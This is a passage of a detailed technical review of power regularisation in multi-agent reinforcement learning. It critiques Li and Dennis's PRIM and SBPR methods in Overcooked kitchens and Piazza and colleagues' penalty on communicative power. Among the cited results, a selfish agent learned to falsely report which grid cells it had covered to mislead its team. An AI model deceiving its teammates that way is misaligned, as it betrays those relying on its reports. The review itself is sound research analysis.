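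In the factory with λ = 0.5, separate work is worth 7 and the line is worth 6, so the agents start by working separately. Then one of them drops a half-finished item on the wrong bench, which would never happen if everyone followed their policies. If the agents had optimised only from the start of the shift, they would now form an assembly line, because it makes more items. The failure would therefore lead them to trust the teammate that failed more than before, because the calculation allows for only one deviation and assumes the teammate is perfectly reliable afterwards.

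Li and Dennis avoid this by requiring each agent to optimise the penalised return from every state, including states it would normally never reach. When the bench is in disarray, the agents again compare about 7 with about 6 and keep working separately.

### Whether a stable outcome exists

A power-regularising equilibrium is a joint policy in which each agent's policy maximises its penalised return from every state, given the others' policies. Li and Dennis set out to prove that one exists in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps. The agents may have different task rewards, although the paper's experiments cover only teams that share one.

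Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if the players can choose their actions at random. But it assumes that a random choice is worth the average of the actions it mixes, and a power penalty breaks this assumption. Suppose a cook can use either the left or the right counter to deliver a plate worth 1 point. A teammate normally stays out of the way, but could block one counter. If the cook always uses the same counter, the teammate could cost it the whole point, so the penalised return is 1 − λ. If the cook picks a counter at random, the teammate can block the chosen one only half the time. The teammate's power falls to ½ and the penalised return rises to 1 − λ/2, which is more than either counter is worth on its own.

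Li and Dennis deal with this by replacing the penalty with an extra player. In their p-adversarial game, chance picks one agent as the target, and only the target's reward counts. With probability p, an adversary interferes during the episode. Chance then picks one time step and one of the target's teammates, and the adversary chooses that teammate's action at that step to minimise the target's return. The teammate follows its own policy at all other times.

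The adversary chooses its move like any other player, so payoffs are again averages and Nash's theorem applies. Li and Dennis then argue that the target's expected return in the game with the adversary equals its penalised return in the original game. If so, policies that are best responses in the game with the adversary are also best responses under the penalty. Choosing the teammate at random corresponds to averaging power over the teammates.

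However, the proof establishes something weaker than the definition requires. It works backwards from the last step and finds, for each state, choices that are best given how everyone will act later. This does not make a policy the best one from every state, and sometimes no policy can be. Suppose a teammate normally ends the game straight away with 5 points for each player, but one deviation would take both players into the Attack-Defense game. If λ = 0.5, the agent would do best to play Y once it got there, since Y is worth 2 and X is worth 1.5. But from the starting state, planning to play X is better:

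X: 5 − 0.5 · (5 − 3) = 4

Y: 5 − 0.5 · (5 − 2) = 3.5

No policy is best from both states, so this game has no equilibrium that meets the definition. The cause is the incentive to rely on a teammate that has just failed, which the definition was meant to remove by requiring policies to be best from every state.

The weaker kind of equilibrium, where each agent makes the best choice in its current state and takes later behaviour as given, does exist for any λ of zero or more. Under the penalty, the value of a mix of actions is never less than the average of their separate values, and it can be more, as in the example of the cook with the two counters. Rosen extended Nash's theorem to games with this property, and we can apply his result one state at a time, starting from the end.

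### Reading λ as a probability

The link to the adversary also suggests an intuitive choice for λ: the chance that a teammate fails. Li and Dennis state that the two games match when p = λ. However, in their derivation the adversary acts with probability λ/T at each of the T steps, and the factor of 1/T is missing from the last line.

We can find the correct relationship directly. Until the adversary acts, everyone follows their policies, so an intervention at step t costs the target exactly the power its teammate has at that step. The adversary interferes with probability p and is equally likely to do so at any of the T steps. The target's expected return is therefore

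U^task − (p / T) · Σₜ Pᵢ(sₜ)

This matches the penalised return if p = λT. The published version, p = λ, is correct only when T = 1, as in the Attack-Defense game.

So λ corresponds to the chance of a deviation per step when each episode has at most one deviation. In a 100-step episode, λ = 0.01 already makes one hostile action certain (p = 1), and λ = 0.25 would require p = 25, which is not a probability. The penalty is still well defined for λ above 0.01, but no version of the adversary game matches it.

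The adversary can also act independently at every step. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), which considers a single agent, an adversary takes over with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action. SBPR, one of the two training methods that Li and Dennis propose, likewise disturbs a teammate's action with probability λ at every step. This is close to the penalty when λT is small. Otherwise the results can be very different, especially if the damage is permanent.

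Suppose any worker on the assembly line could jam it for the rest of the shift with a single action. A teammate's power is then 12 at the first step, when the whole output is at stake, and falls steadily to 0.12 at the last step. These values add up to 606 because the penalty counts the loss of each item at every step until the line makes it. The table compares the penalised return with the average number of items the line would make if somebody jammed it with probability λ at each step.

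| λ | Penalised return | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.39 | 11.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.94 | 7.53 |
| 0.05 | −18.30 | 2.27 |

At λ = 0.05, the penalised return is far below zero, although the line can't make fewer than zero items. For long episodes, it is therefore safer to treat λ as the amount of task reward an agent would give up to reduce power by one point. A designer who knows how often teammates fail can use that rate as λ only if more than one failure per episode is unlikely.

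### Several equilibria, and poor ones

Even when an equilibrium exists, there may be more than one, and the agents may settle on a bad one. Suppose two agents can lift a heavy box together, which earns the team 6 points, or each carry a light box, which earns 2 points apiece. Lifting the heavy box alone earns nothing. If both lift the heavy box, either could reduce the team's reward from 6 to 2 by switching to a light one. If both carry light boxes, either could reduce it from 4 to 2 by trying to lift the heavy one.

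With λ = 0.25, lifting together is worth 6 − 0.25 · 4 = 5 to each agent, and carrying light boxes is worth 4 − 0.25 · 2 = 3.5. Both are equilibria, because an agent that switches on its own gets only 2, and one that chooses between the boxes at random also does worse than if it had kept to its original choice. Agents that have learned to carry light boxes can therefore get stuck doing so, even though lifting together would be better with or without the penalty.

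A more serious problem is that the objective penalises each agent only for the power that others have over it. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid depending on its teammates, but no direct reason to make itself less dangerous to them.

Suppose one cook makes soup in a shared pot while another, the helper, works nearby. The team earns 20 points if the helper stands beside the pot, where it could spoil the soup, and 19 if it stands further away, where it can't. The cook could instead use a private pot that the helper can't reach. The team then earns 16 points with the helper in its usual place and 15 with the helper further away. We assume that the cook has no power over the helper, and we count only the helper's power while the soup is cooking.

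With λ = 0.5, using the shared pot with the helper beside it is worth only 10 to the cook, so the cook switches to the private pot and gets 16. The helper has no penalty to reduce, so it stays where it is, which earns the team one more point whichever pot the cook uses. The team gets 16 points, although it could have had 19 without giving either agent any power. The 19-point arrangement is not an equilibrium, because the helper would return to the pot to earn the extra point.

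Sharing a task reward does not prevent this, since the penalties still differ between agents. In ordinary cooperative training, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but under Li and Dennis's objective, a joint policy that is better for every agent may not be one.

### Influence on teammates' decisions

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's effect on its teammates' policies instead of their rewards. It defines instrumental empowerment, a form of transfer empowerment, as the most information an agent's action can carry into a teammate's next action, across all the policies the agent could follow.

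In practice, they measure the effect of the actions that trained agents actually take. Agents in their games choose their actions at the same time, but the researchers process these actions one by one in a random order. After each one, they check whether the agents whose turn is still to come have become more certain about what to do. An agent's certainty is

log₂ (number of actions) − H(A | s)

where H(A | s) is the entropy of its policy in that state. A teammate that is equally likely to take any of six actions has a certainty of 0. If somebody else's move leaves it choosing evenly between two actions, its certainty rises to 1.58 bits, and the agent that moved gets the credit. Averaging over many steps and orders gives the agent's Intended Cooperation Value. A second version gives credit for moves that make agents more likely to act alike when placed in the same position.

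Selmonaj and colleagues equate the change in certainty with mutual information, but this can't hold for every move. Mutual information is never negative, but a move can leave a teammate less certain.

They first tested the measure in a foraging game where three agents must surround an apple and then pick it up at the same time. When one agent moved into place below the apple, its teammates became more certain about where to go, and their expected return increased. Over 500 episodes, the agents generally helped each other by making each other more certain.

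The results were different in a game of tag. As predators approached, the prey became more certain about what to do, presumably because it had to flee, but its expected return tended to fall. In simulated football, on average, neither teammates nor opponents had much effect on the certainty or expected return of the player with the ball, although that player often changed its strategy in response to them.

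Greater certainty can therefore accompany either help or harm. This is not a serious problem for Selmonaj and colleagues, who use the measure to explain trained agents' behaviour from their policies alone. But penalising this kind of influence during training would discourage the agent in the foraging game from showing its teammates where to go.

Adversarial power separates helpful signals from threats more clearly, because it counts only what an agent could take away. But it is also high in the foraging game, since any of the three agents can stop the others from getting the apple by refusing to pick it up. The game's rules give them that power, and the team can't reduce it without giving up the apple.

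## Training with the penalty, and the results in Overcooked

Li and Dennis proposed two ways to train a team towards the power-regularised objective. In Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), the reward stays the same, but a teammate sometimes takes a hostile action during training. In Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), the teammates behave normally, and the agent's reward at each step falls by λ times their estimated power. They tested both methods on Overcooked in 2023. PRIM greatly reduced the damage one hostile action could do, but the teams lost about a tenth of their task reward.

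### Finding the most harmful action

Both methods require finding the teammate's action that would hurt the agent most. In Overcooked, a program could try all six actions, but this becomes too slow when there are many. Li and Dennis therefore train an extra policy, the adversary, to pick the most harmful action.

Suppose agent i is learning and j is its teammate. The adversary takes j's place for one step in state s, and its reward is

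Vᵢ(s) − r − γ · Vᵢ(s′)

Here r is i's reward for that step, s′ is the next state, and Vᵢ is i's estimate of its own return. The adversary so learns to cause the largest possible drop in i's expected return. In the earlier example, a tomato in the onion soup cuts the expected return from 60 to 40, so the adversary gets a reward of 20 (ignoring the discount).

The term Vᵢ(s) is the same whatever the adversary does, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Li and Dennis include it to reduce noise, because without it the adversary's reward would depend mostly on how promising the state already was.

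Every agent needs an adversary for each of its teammates, so a pair of cooks needs two adversaries and a team of ten needs 90.

The agents and adversaries learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard algorithm runs the current policy, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each round of training updates one agent, then the other, then their adversaries.

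### SBPR: a teammate that sometimes attacks

At the start of each SBPR episode, the program picks one agent to learn and one teammate to disturb. At every step, the adversary chooses the teammate's action with probability p; otherwise, the teammate follows its own policy. The learner receives the ordinary task reward, and the program updates only the learner's policy from that episode.

SBPR therefore uses no penalty. The agent avoids depending on its teammate because it has lost points when the teammate attacked. SBPR is a useful comparison for PRIM because it shows how much an agent can learn from faulty teammates alone.

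Li and Dennis set p equal to λ. In their main experiment, λ was 0.25, so the adversary chose about 26 of the teammate's actions in each 105-step episode. The game in their existence proof allows the adversary to choose only one. If the damage from separate attacks adds up, SBPR and the penalty should still favour similar behaviour, but not if one attack does permanent damage.

### PRIM: a penalty at every step

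PRIM compares what happened with what would have happened if the teammate had attacked. For each step of an episode, the program does the following:

1. It lets both agents act normally and records the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It resets the simulator to the state before the step, replaces the teammate's action with the adversary's choice, and records the reward r_adv and the next state s′_adv.
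3. It estimates the teammate's power as (r + γ · Vᵢ(s′)) − (r_adv + γ · Vᵢ(s′_adv)).
4. It gives the agent its task reward minus λ times that estimate, and the episode continues from s′.

If the agent would lose 20 points when its teammate drops the tomato, and λ is 0.25, the agent loses 5 points on that step even though the teammate never drops it.

PRIM's reset requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state to see what a different action would have done. This is easy in a computer game but impossible with real robots in a warehouse. Li and Dennis suggest that future versions could learn a model of the environment instead. SBPR needs no reset because it only follows the path on which the attack really happened.

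The definition of adversarial power averages over the random choices in the agents' policies, but PRIM uses the actions they took. If a cook sometimes uses the shared pot and sometimes its private one, an average would give both choices the same penalty, and PPO could not attribute the penalty to the choice that exposed the cook to its partner.

In step 3, PRIM also saves computation by simulating only each hypothetical attack and using the value function to estimate the rest of the episode. For a 105-step episode, this takes 105 extra steps. An exact calculation would have to play out the rest of the episode after every attack, which would take about 5,460 extra steps, or more if the simulator is random and each attack needs several trials.

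This means PRIM's estimate can differ from the definition. Adversarial power is a loss of task return, but in the published pseudocode Vᵢ learns from the penalised reward. Suppose a spoilt soup reduces task return by 20 points, but also reduces the agent's future penalties by 4 points because there is less left to lose. PRIM would estimate the teammate's power as 16. The results below don't depend on this estimate, because Li and Dennis measured power separately by trying every action and playing out the consequences. This was slow, so they did it only once every several hundred training iterations.

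### Training from random states

The value function gives good estimates only for situations the agent has experienced, and a trained team would normally never see a pot that contains two onions and a tomato. Li and Dennis therefore start training episodes from random states, so the agents learn how to recover from an attack and what the resulting states are worth. Random starts also make the game easier to learn, because a cook that begins with a finished soup in front of it can learn to deliver soup before learning to make it.

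However, random starts can improve a team without any penalty. In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, they caused most of the gain with unfamiliar partners, and in some layouts they also helped agents work with their training partners. In the Coordination Ring layout, the average score with the training partner rose from 214 to 269. Li and Dennis report no comparison of PRIM with and without random starts, so we can't tell from their results how much of PRIM's effect depends on random starts.

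### Two small games

Li and Dennis first checked both methods in games where they could calculate the best action. One was a larger version of the Attack-Defense game, in which an agent chooses among five levels of caution. The least cautious action earns 3 points normally but loses 2 if the other player attacks. The most cautious earns 1 point in either case. With λ = 0.5, the best choice is an intermediate level that earns 2 points normally and 0.75 under attack, for a penalised return of 1.375.

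The other was Coin Division, which has four players. One of them, the divider, places five coins in bins, each of which belongs to a particular group of players. The group's members then accept or reject the coins in their bin. If they all accept, each coin yields as many points as the group has members, but a single rejection destroys the coins. The three players other than the divider accept 90 per cent of the time.

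The largest group consists of these three players. A coin in their bin is worth 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.19 points on average, but any of the three can destroy it. A coin in a bin that belongs to the divider and one other player is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points on average, and only one player can destroy it. If all four players share the payoff, as Li and Dennis assume in their experiments, the average power over the divider is 2.19 per coin for the large group and 0.6 for the pair. With λ = 0.5, the penalised returns are about 1.09 and 1.5, so the divider should choose the pair.

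Both methods found the best actions for every value of λ between 0 and 1 that Li and Dennis tried. This suggests that the training works as intended when the problem is small.

Coin Division also shows a weakness in averaging power over teammates. The divider shares one bin with a single partner and another bin with a different partner. If the divider puts all five coins into one of these bins, the partner who shares it can destroy 9 points. If the divider splits the coins three and two between the bins, neither partner can destroy more than 5.4 points. But the average power is 3 in both cases, so the penalty gives the divider no reason to split the coins, even though concentrated power was the original worry.

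### A shared pot and two private ones

The main experiment used a kitchen called Close-Pot-Far-Pot. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes, and either kind is worth 20 points. The cooks share a pot in the middle of the kitchen, and each also has a pot further away that the other can't reach.

The cooks can divide the work in three main ways. In 105 steps, they can make 7 soups by using the middle pot as an assembly line. They make 9 if one uses the middle pot and the other uses its private pot, and 8 if both use their private pots.

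The best-scoring arrangement is also risky. If the onion cook uses the middle pot, the tomato cook could drop a tomato into the onion soup on the way to its own private pot. If both cooks use private pots, neither can spoil the other's soup.

Li and Dennis trained five teams with each method at λ = 0.25. The table gives averages over those teams, with standard deviations for power. Power is the total over an episode, and the penalised return is the task reward minus a quarter of that total.

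| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Penalised return (agents 0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 ± 48 | 204 ± 26 | 50.6 and 53.9 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 ± 40 | 71 ± 14 | 64.6 and 76.4 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 ± 9 | 77 ± 19 | 72.9 and 75.2 |

Nine soups at 20 points each would total 180, so the reported scores presumably give later soups less weight. PRIM reduced the task reward by 10 per cent, which is close to the difference between nine soups and eight. The teams trained with PRIM or SBPR appear to have switched to their private pots.

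The penalty therefore made ordinary coordination worse. This was bound to happen in this kitchen, because training on task reward alone had already found the best of the three arrangements.

In return, PRIM cut the power over each agent by about 60 per cent. Some power remained because the cooks share their points. A cook that wastes a step delays its own soups, which lowers its partner's score too, even if the partner's pot is safe.

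A team trained with PRIM outscores one trained on task reward alone only if hostile actions are frequent or happen at the worst possible moments. Averaged over 105 steps, power is about 2 points per step in the team trained on task reward alone and about 0.8 in the PRIM team. If one cook took a single hostile action at a random moment, the task-reward team would score about 103 and the PRIM team about 94.

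SBPR did almost as well as PRIM, with practically the same task reward and power over agent 1. The power over agent 0 was higher, which Li and Dennis attribute to noisier training data, but it varied a lot between runs. With only five teams per method, this is weak evidence that the penalty works better than training with a faulty teammate when λ is this large.

Li and Dennis also removed parts of PRIM to see which ones mattered:

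| Version of PRIM | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.4 | 86 ± 9 | 77 ± 19 |
| Adversary's reward without Vᵢ(s) | 94.3 | 81 ± 15 | 59 ± 17 |
| Exhaustive search instead of a learned adversary | 94.5 | 94 ± 20 | 97 ± 27 |
| Full playouts instead of the value function | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without Vᵢ(s) in its reward, the adversary was slower to learn that the tomato was the most harmful action, but the agents did no worse. Replacing the adversary with an exhaustive search also made little difference, as expected with only six actions to try. The value-function shortcut was essential. Without it, training was so slow that the agents got through only 2 million steps in the time available and never delivered a soup. Their power was zero only because they had no reward to lose. This last test had three runs instead of five, according to the published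 version of the paper by Li and Dennis.

### When a mistake causes an explosion

A spoilt soup is a minor failure, so Li and Dennis also built a version with much higher stakes, called Explosion. The kitchen has the same layout, but the ingredients represent chemicals, and mixing different ones causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. They lowered λ to 0.0001, so a teammate that could cause an explosion in one step adds about 10 points to the penalty.

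| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| SBPR, adversary always interacts | 65.5 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

PRIM again gave up about 10 per cent of the task reward, but this time it cut power by a factor of more than 1,000. A single hostile action at a random moment would lose a team trained only on task reward about 1,800 points on average, compared with a little over 1 point for a PRIM team. Losing one soup to PRIM would therefore be worthwhile even if hostile actions were very rare.

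This is the strongest result for the penalty. But the table shows the damage from hypothetical attacks. No explosion happens as long as both cooks follow their trained policies, so someone sure that they would never deviate would still prefer the team that makes nine soups.

The large standard deviations arise mainly because the cooks can swap roles. In some runs agent 0 uses the middle pot and is vulnerable to its partner, and in others agent 1 is. SBPR's figures are about what we would see if agent 0 was vulnerable in four of the five runs and agent 1 in the other. The total power over the two agents is about 376,000 with SBPR and 382,000 with training on task reward alone, so SBPR barely reduced the danger.

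SBPR does poorly here because attacks are rare. A total of about 380,000 points corresponds to roughly four steps per episode at which a wrong ingredient would cause an explosion. If the adversary acts at each of those steps with probability 0.0001, an explosion occurs about once in 2,500 episodes, and the agent loses 100,000 points at once. With PRIM, the agent loses about 10 points at each of those steps. The average loss is the same, but small, regular penalties are much easier to learn from than rare, large ones.

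SBPR was also sensitive to PPO's settings. Li and Dennis had to limit the size of each update more strictly and encourage random exploration for longer. Depending on the settings, the agents either ignored the risk of an explosion or settled on an assembly line that avoided it but made fewer soups than PRIM's arrangement.

In another test, they replaced SBPR's learned adversary with one that always chose "interact", the action that drops an ingredient into the pot. This made the attacks more effective from the start and led to teams with little power, but the teams cooked poorly and the task reward fell to 65.5. Li and Dennis explain that SBPR depends on the learned adversary being ineffective early in training, which gives the agents time to learn how to make soup before the heavy losses begin.

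### What one kitchen leaves open

Both Overcooked experiments used two cooks in the same layout, which happened to offer a safe arrangement that produced just one soup fewer than the best one. Many tasks have no such alternative. If the kitchen had only the middle pot, the cooks could reduce each other's power only by working less efficiently or making no soup.

Both cooks could see the whole kitchen, which also made danger easy to recognise. A cook that couldn't see what its partner was carrying would have to guess whether the partner could spoil the soup, and its value function would have to evaluate attacks from incomplete information. Li and Dennis did not test whether PRIM still works in that case.

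The results are also limited because the researchers measured the same one-step power that they had penalised. They did not report how many soups a team makes if one cook stops working for the rest of the episode. The soup counts suggest that the penalty would not help in that case. If both cooks use private pots, they make 8 soups, presumably 4 each. If one moves to the middle pot, the total rises to 9, so that cook presumably makes 5. If its partner then stops without getting in the way, the remaining cook would still make 5 soups, compared with 4 in the safer arrangement.

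The private pots protect a cook from an interfering partner, even if the interference lasts longer than one step, because the partner can't reach that cook's pot. But they do not make up for a missing partner, so someone worried mainly about breakdowns would learn little from the fall in adversarial power.

### Related experiments since 2023

No independent team appears to have repeated the Overcooked experiments. In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) extended the penalty to the power agents hold through messages, but they used other games.

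*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original setting. Its method, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), trains each agent against an adversary that replaces its partner, as SBPR does. The adversary can act at every step but is penalised for straying too far from the partner's actual policy, so the agent prepares more for plausible mistakes than for the worst possible action.

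Qu and colleagues tested SRPO in a simple kitchen where the cooks shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each cook also lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 for a collision. Ordinary training always led to free-riding, with one cook standing still while the other did the work. With SRPO, both cooks worked, and they scored higher even with their usual partners. They also kept their scores when paired with cooks from other training runs.

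So training against a hostile partner can improve coordination as well as robustness when ordinary training has settled on a poor arrangement. A cook that relies on its partner to do everything has a lot to lose if the partner stops, so the adversary gives it an incentive to work. In Close-Pot-Far-Pot, both cooks were already working and had found the best arrangement, so there was no room for coordination to improve. It also matters that each cook's own moves reduce its individual reward, because a cook can then gain by staying idle even when this makes the team do worse.

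The benefit did not carry over to every game. Qu and colleagues trained two chasers to catch a runner. With the usual partner and runner, SRPO scored slightly lower than ordinary training, but it did better with unfamiliar ones. This result is closer to the trade-off that Li and Dennis found.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) directly tests agents with noisy partners. The researchers disturbed a partner's actions by increasing amounts in a version of Overcooked and measured how much of the original reward remained. Risk-averse agents held up well. In a separate test with unfamiliar partners, agents that chose somewhat randomly but were not risk-averse did about as well as agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium, so the researchers attribute the advantage to risk aversion rather than randomness. Li and Dennis could run the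 same kind of disturbance test on teams trained with PRIM to see how the teams cope when the deviations really happen.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why SBPR is so delicate. It shows that an adversary in a cooperative game can often ruin the result whatever the other agent does. The other agent then has nothing to learn from the attack, and training stalls. SBPR reduces this problem by letting the adversary act only some of the time, but the collapse in task reward when the adversary always interacts suggests that this is not always enough.

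Lauffer and colleagues solve the problem by allowing only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner. An agent trained this way learns to adapt to competent partners with unfamiliar habits. Li and Dennis also want protection from a partner that breaks down or sets out to do harm, whose behaviour may not be a best response to any partner.

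## Limiting the power that agents hold through messages

The cooks in Li and Dennis's kitchen could harm each other only through what they did with the pots and ingredients. In many teams, agents also learn to send messages, so one agent can harm the others by misinforming them. Piazza and colleagues extended the power penalty to this case in 2024. Their 2025 revision, retitled *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*, adds a third test game and calls the method communicative power regularisation (CPR).

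### How senders gain power

Messages between agents are often cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty for sending, don't bind the sender and can't be checked. They have no direct effect on the task, so a sender has power only if the receivers act on what it sends. Training on a shared reward encourages receivers to do this, because every sender is also trying to raise the team's score. Its messages are therefore usually worth following, and the receivers never learn to doubt them.

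Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much damage this trust allows. They trained teams whose members exchanged learned messages about what they could see. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. The selfish agent could send messages in only one of the two versions. The table shows the cooperative agents' average return.

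| Task | Original team | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering one side of a grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching assigned goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

In the last task, the selfish agent did almost no harm unless it could send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded the messages from the coverage tasks and found that the selfish agent was falsely reporting which cells it had covered. Nobody had trained it to deceive, but agents earned points only for cells no one had visited yet, so it gained by misleading the others.

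The team recovered most of its losses by training for longer alongside the selfish agent, without any penalty on power. However, the selfish agent was no longer learning during this training, and it might have found new lies if it had been. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work.

### Measuring the power of a message

Piazza and colleagues divide an agent's power over a teammate into two parts. Implicit power is what the agent can do without messages, much like the adversarial power that Li and Dennis penalise. Communicative power is what it can do by sending a different message. In simplified form, the communicative power that agent j has over agent i is

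Q(h, m, a) − min over m′ of Q(h, m′, a)

Here h is the information agent i has without the message, m is the message it received from agent j, and a is the action it takes. Q is i's expected return, and m′ is the message that would minimise Q.

Suppose a cook is about to walk to a pot that it can't see. Its partner has signalled that the soup is ready, so the cook expects to earn 20 points. Had the partner signalled that the pot was empty, the cook would expect 0 points from the same walk. The partner's communicative power is the difference, 20 points. If the cook ignored its partner's signals, it would expect the same number of points in both cases, and the partner would have no communicative power over it.

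This modified measure has a weakness, because it uses the same action a in both terms. A message doesn't fill or empty the pot, so the difference shows how much the cook learns from the message, which may not match the harm a lie could do. If the cook could only walk to the pot, a lie would change nothing, but the measured power would still be 20. To measure the harm, we would have to let the cook choose again after the false message and count the points it actually earned.

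In teams of more than two agents, Piazza and colleagues penalise only the power of the most powerful teammate, whereas Li and Dennis penalise the teammates' average power. Penalising the maximum deals better with concentrated power. In the Coin Division game, for example, it would give the divider a reason to split its coins between two partners, which penalising the average did not.

### A penalty that looks like a bonus

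For training, Piazza and colleagues replace the expected returns with immediate rewards. The agent's reward at each step becomes

r + λ · r_adv

where r is the ordinary reward and r_adv is the reward the agent would get for the same action if its teammate's message and action were both hostile. The plus sign makes this look like a bonus, but we can rewrite it as

r + λ · r_adv = (1 + λ) · [r − (λ / (1 + λ)) · (r − r_adv)]

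The difference r − r_adv is the teammate's power over that step. The factor 1 + λ scales every reward equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The formula therefore has the same effect as subtracting power with a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

The values of λ in the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable. In Piazza and colleagues' experiments, λ = 0.75 acts as a weight of 0.43, λ = 0.3 as 0.23 and λ = 0.25 as 0.20. Their λ would have to be 0.33 to match the weight of 0.25 that Li and Dennis used in their main experiment. The effective weight stays below 1 however large λ becomes.

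Because the penalty uses only immediate rewards, it also misses delayed damage. When a cook drops a tomato into onion soup, nobody loses points until the soup should have been delivered. At the step when the tomato goes in, r and r_adv are equal, so the penalty is zero. PRIM avoids this problem because it includes the estimated value of the next state.

### Two doors and a message

The first test simplifies a game from *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021). A red agent can open a red door or wait. A blue agent can open the red door, open a blue door or wait. The blue door must not open before the red one. A third agent sends the blue agent a message about whether the red agent is friendly or hostile.

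If both doors are open at step t, the blue agent earns 1/(t − 1) points. It can finish at step 2 and earn 1 point by trusting a friendly red agent to open the red door. If it opens both doors itself, it finishes at step 3 and earns half a point, but it doesn't depend on another agent.

Suppose opening the blue door first loses 1 point. With the modified reward, trusting the red agent is worth 1 − λ, because a hostile red agent would leave its door shut. Opening both doors is worth ½ + ½λ, since the red agent can't interfere. The blue agent should therefore stop trusting the red agent once λ exceeds ⅓. Piazza and colleagues trained the agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and set λ to 0.75. The blue agent did learn to open both doors.

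| Blue agent | Blue reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and scored with a friendly partner, no penalty | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Trained with a hostile sender | 0.499 | 3.00 |
| No penalty, hostile messages at test | 0.368 | 3.64 |
| Penalty, hostile messages at test | 0.497 | 3.02 |

Under hostile messages, the power penalty worked almost as well as training with a hostile sender. But the cautious strategy of opening both doors earns only half as much as cooperating with a friendly partner. If a blue agent that trusts messages earns 1 point when they are honest and 0.368 when they are hostile, caution is better on average only when more than about 80 per cent of episodes involve hostile messages.

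The 0.368 probably does not belong to the agent that had earned 1 point, though Piazza and colleagues' discussion implies that it does. An agent that has learned to open the blue door straight away should fail when a hostile red agent waits, and so lose points instead of being briefly delayed. Piazza and colleagues also trained a blue agent against a hostile red agent with mostly accurate messages, and the figure would fit that agent better. If a deceived agent lost 1 point each time, caution would be the better policy once hostile messages occurred in more than a quarter of episodes.

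The training results raise another doubt. The row for the penalised team is labelled "cooperative", but it lists a reward of 0.464 for the blue agent and −0.464 for the red agent. Cooperating agents in this game should have the same reward. The label may simply be wrong. But if the red agent was hostile during training, the blue agent could have learned to be cautious from experience, with or without the penalty.

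Even if the penalty caused the change, it may not have penalised messages. The reward in this game depends only on the doors and the time, and the published formula keeps the blue agent's action fixed. Replacing the message therefore doesn't change r_adv, which only the red agent's hostile action can lower. As written, the formula penalises ordinary adversarial power in this game, so the experiment doesn't show what a separate penalty on communicative power would add.

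### Hunting without messages

The second test comes from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018). Three predators search a 5-by-5 grid for stationary prey. Each predator sees only the cells around it, so a message from one that has found the prey saves the others time. Piazza and colleagues trained predators with λ = 0.25 and gave them 20 steps to succeed.

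| Condition | Success without the penalty | Success with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with messages (training) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooperative, without messages (test) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Competitive, with messages (test) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The penalised predators could find the prey without help, which is useful if a radio fails. But missing messages are a much milder problem than false ones, and agents trained without messages would also have learned to search alone.

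The success rate also doesn't measure how long the search took. On a grid of the same size, Singh and colleagues found that agents trained without messages needed about 16.5 steps on average, compared with 8.9 for agents that could communicate. A team could therefore take almost twice as long and still finish within 20 steps. Piazza and colleagues don't report the number of steps, so the penalty may have made coordination worse without affecting the success rate.

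The competitive result is the most striking but the hardest to interpret. In Singh and colleagues' competitive version, predators that reach the prey must divide the reward, so each has less reason to call the others. They note that this setting isn't fully adversarial, since predators can still benefit from sharing information early in the search. It also doesn't necessarily involve hostile messages.

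Changing the reward also can't affect the actions of agents that have finished learning. If the same three predators had played together with the same messages, their success rate should have stayed at 1.0. It fell to zero, so something else must have changed, such as the partners or the definition of success, but Piazza and colleagues don't explain what.

They ran 1,000 test episodes, which is more than enough to distinguish 0.84 from 1.0 for a particular trained team, but they don't say how many times they repeated the training in this game or in the one with the doors. Li and Dennis trained five teams with each method, and Lin and colleagues used ten training runs, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance.

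### Deliberately hostile senders

The revised study's third test provides better evidence about hostile messages. It uses Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid-coverage task, with some agents trained to disrupt the others through the communication channel. Piazza and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and averaged the cooperative agents' scores over 100 trials.

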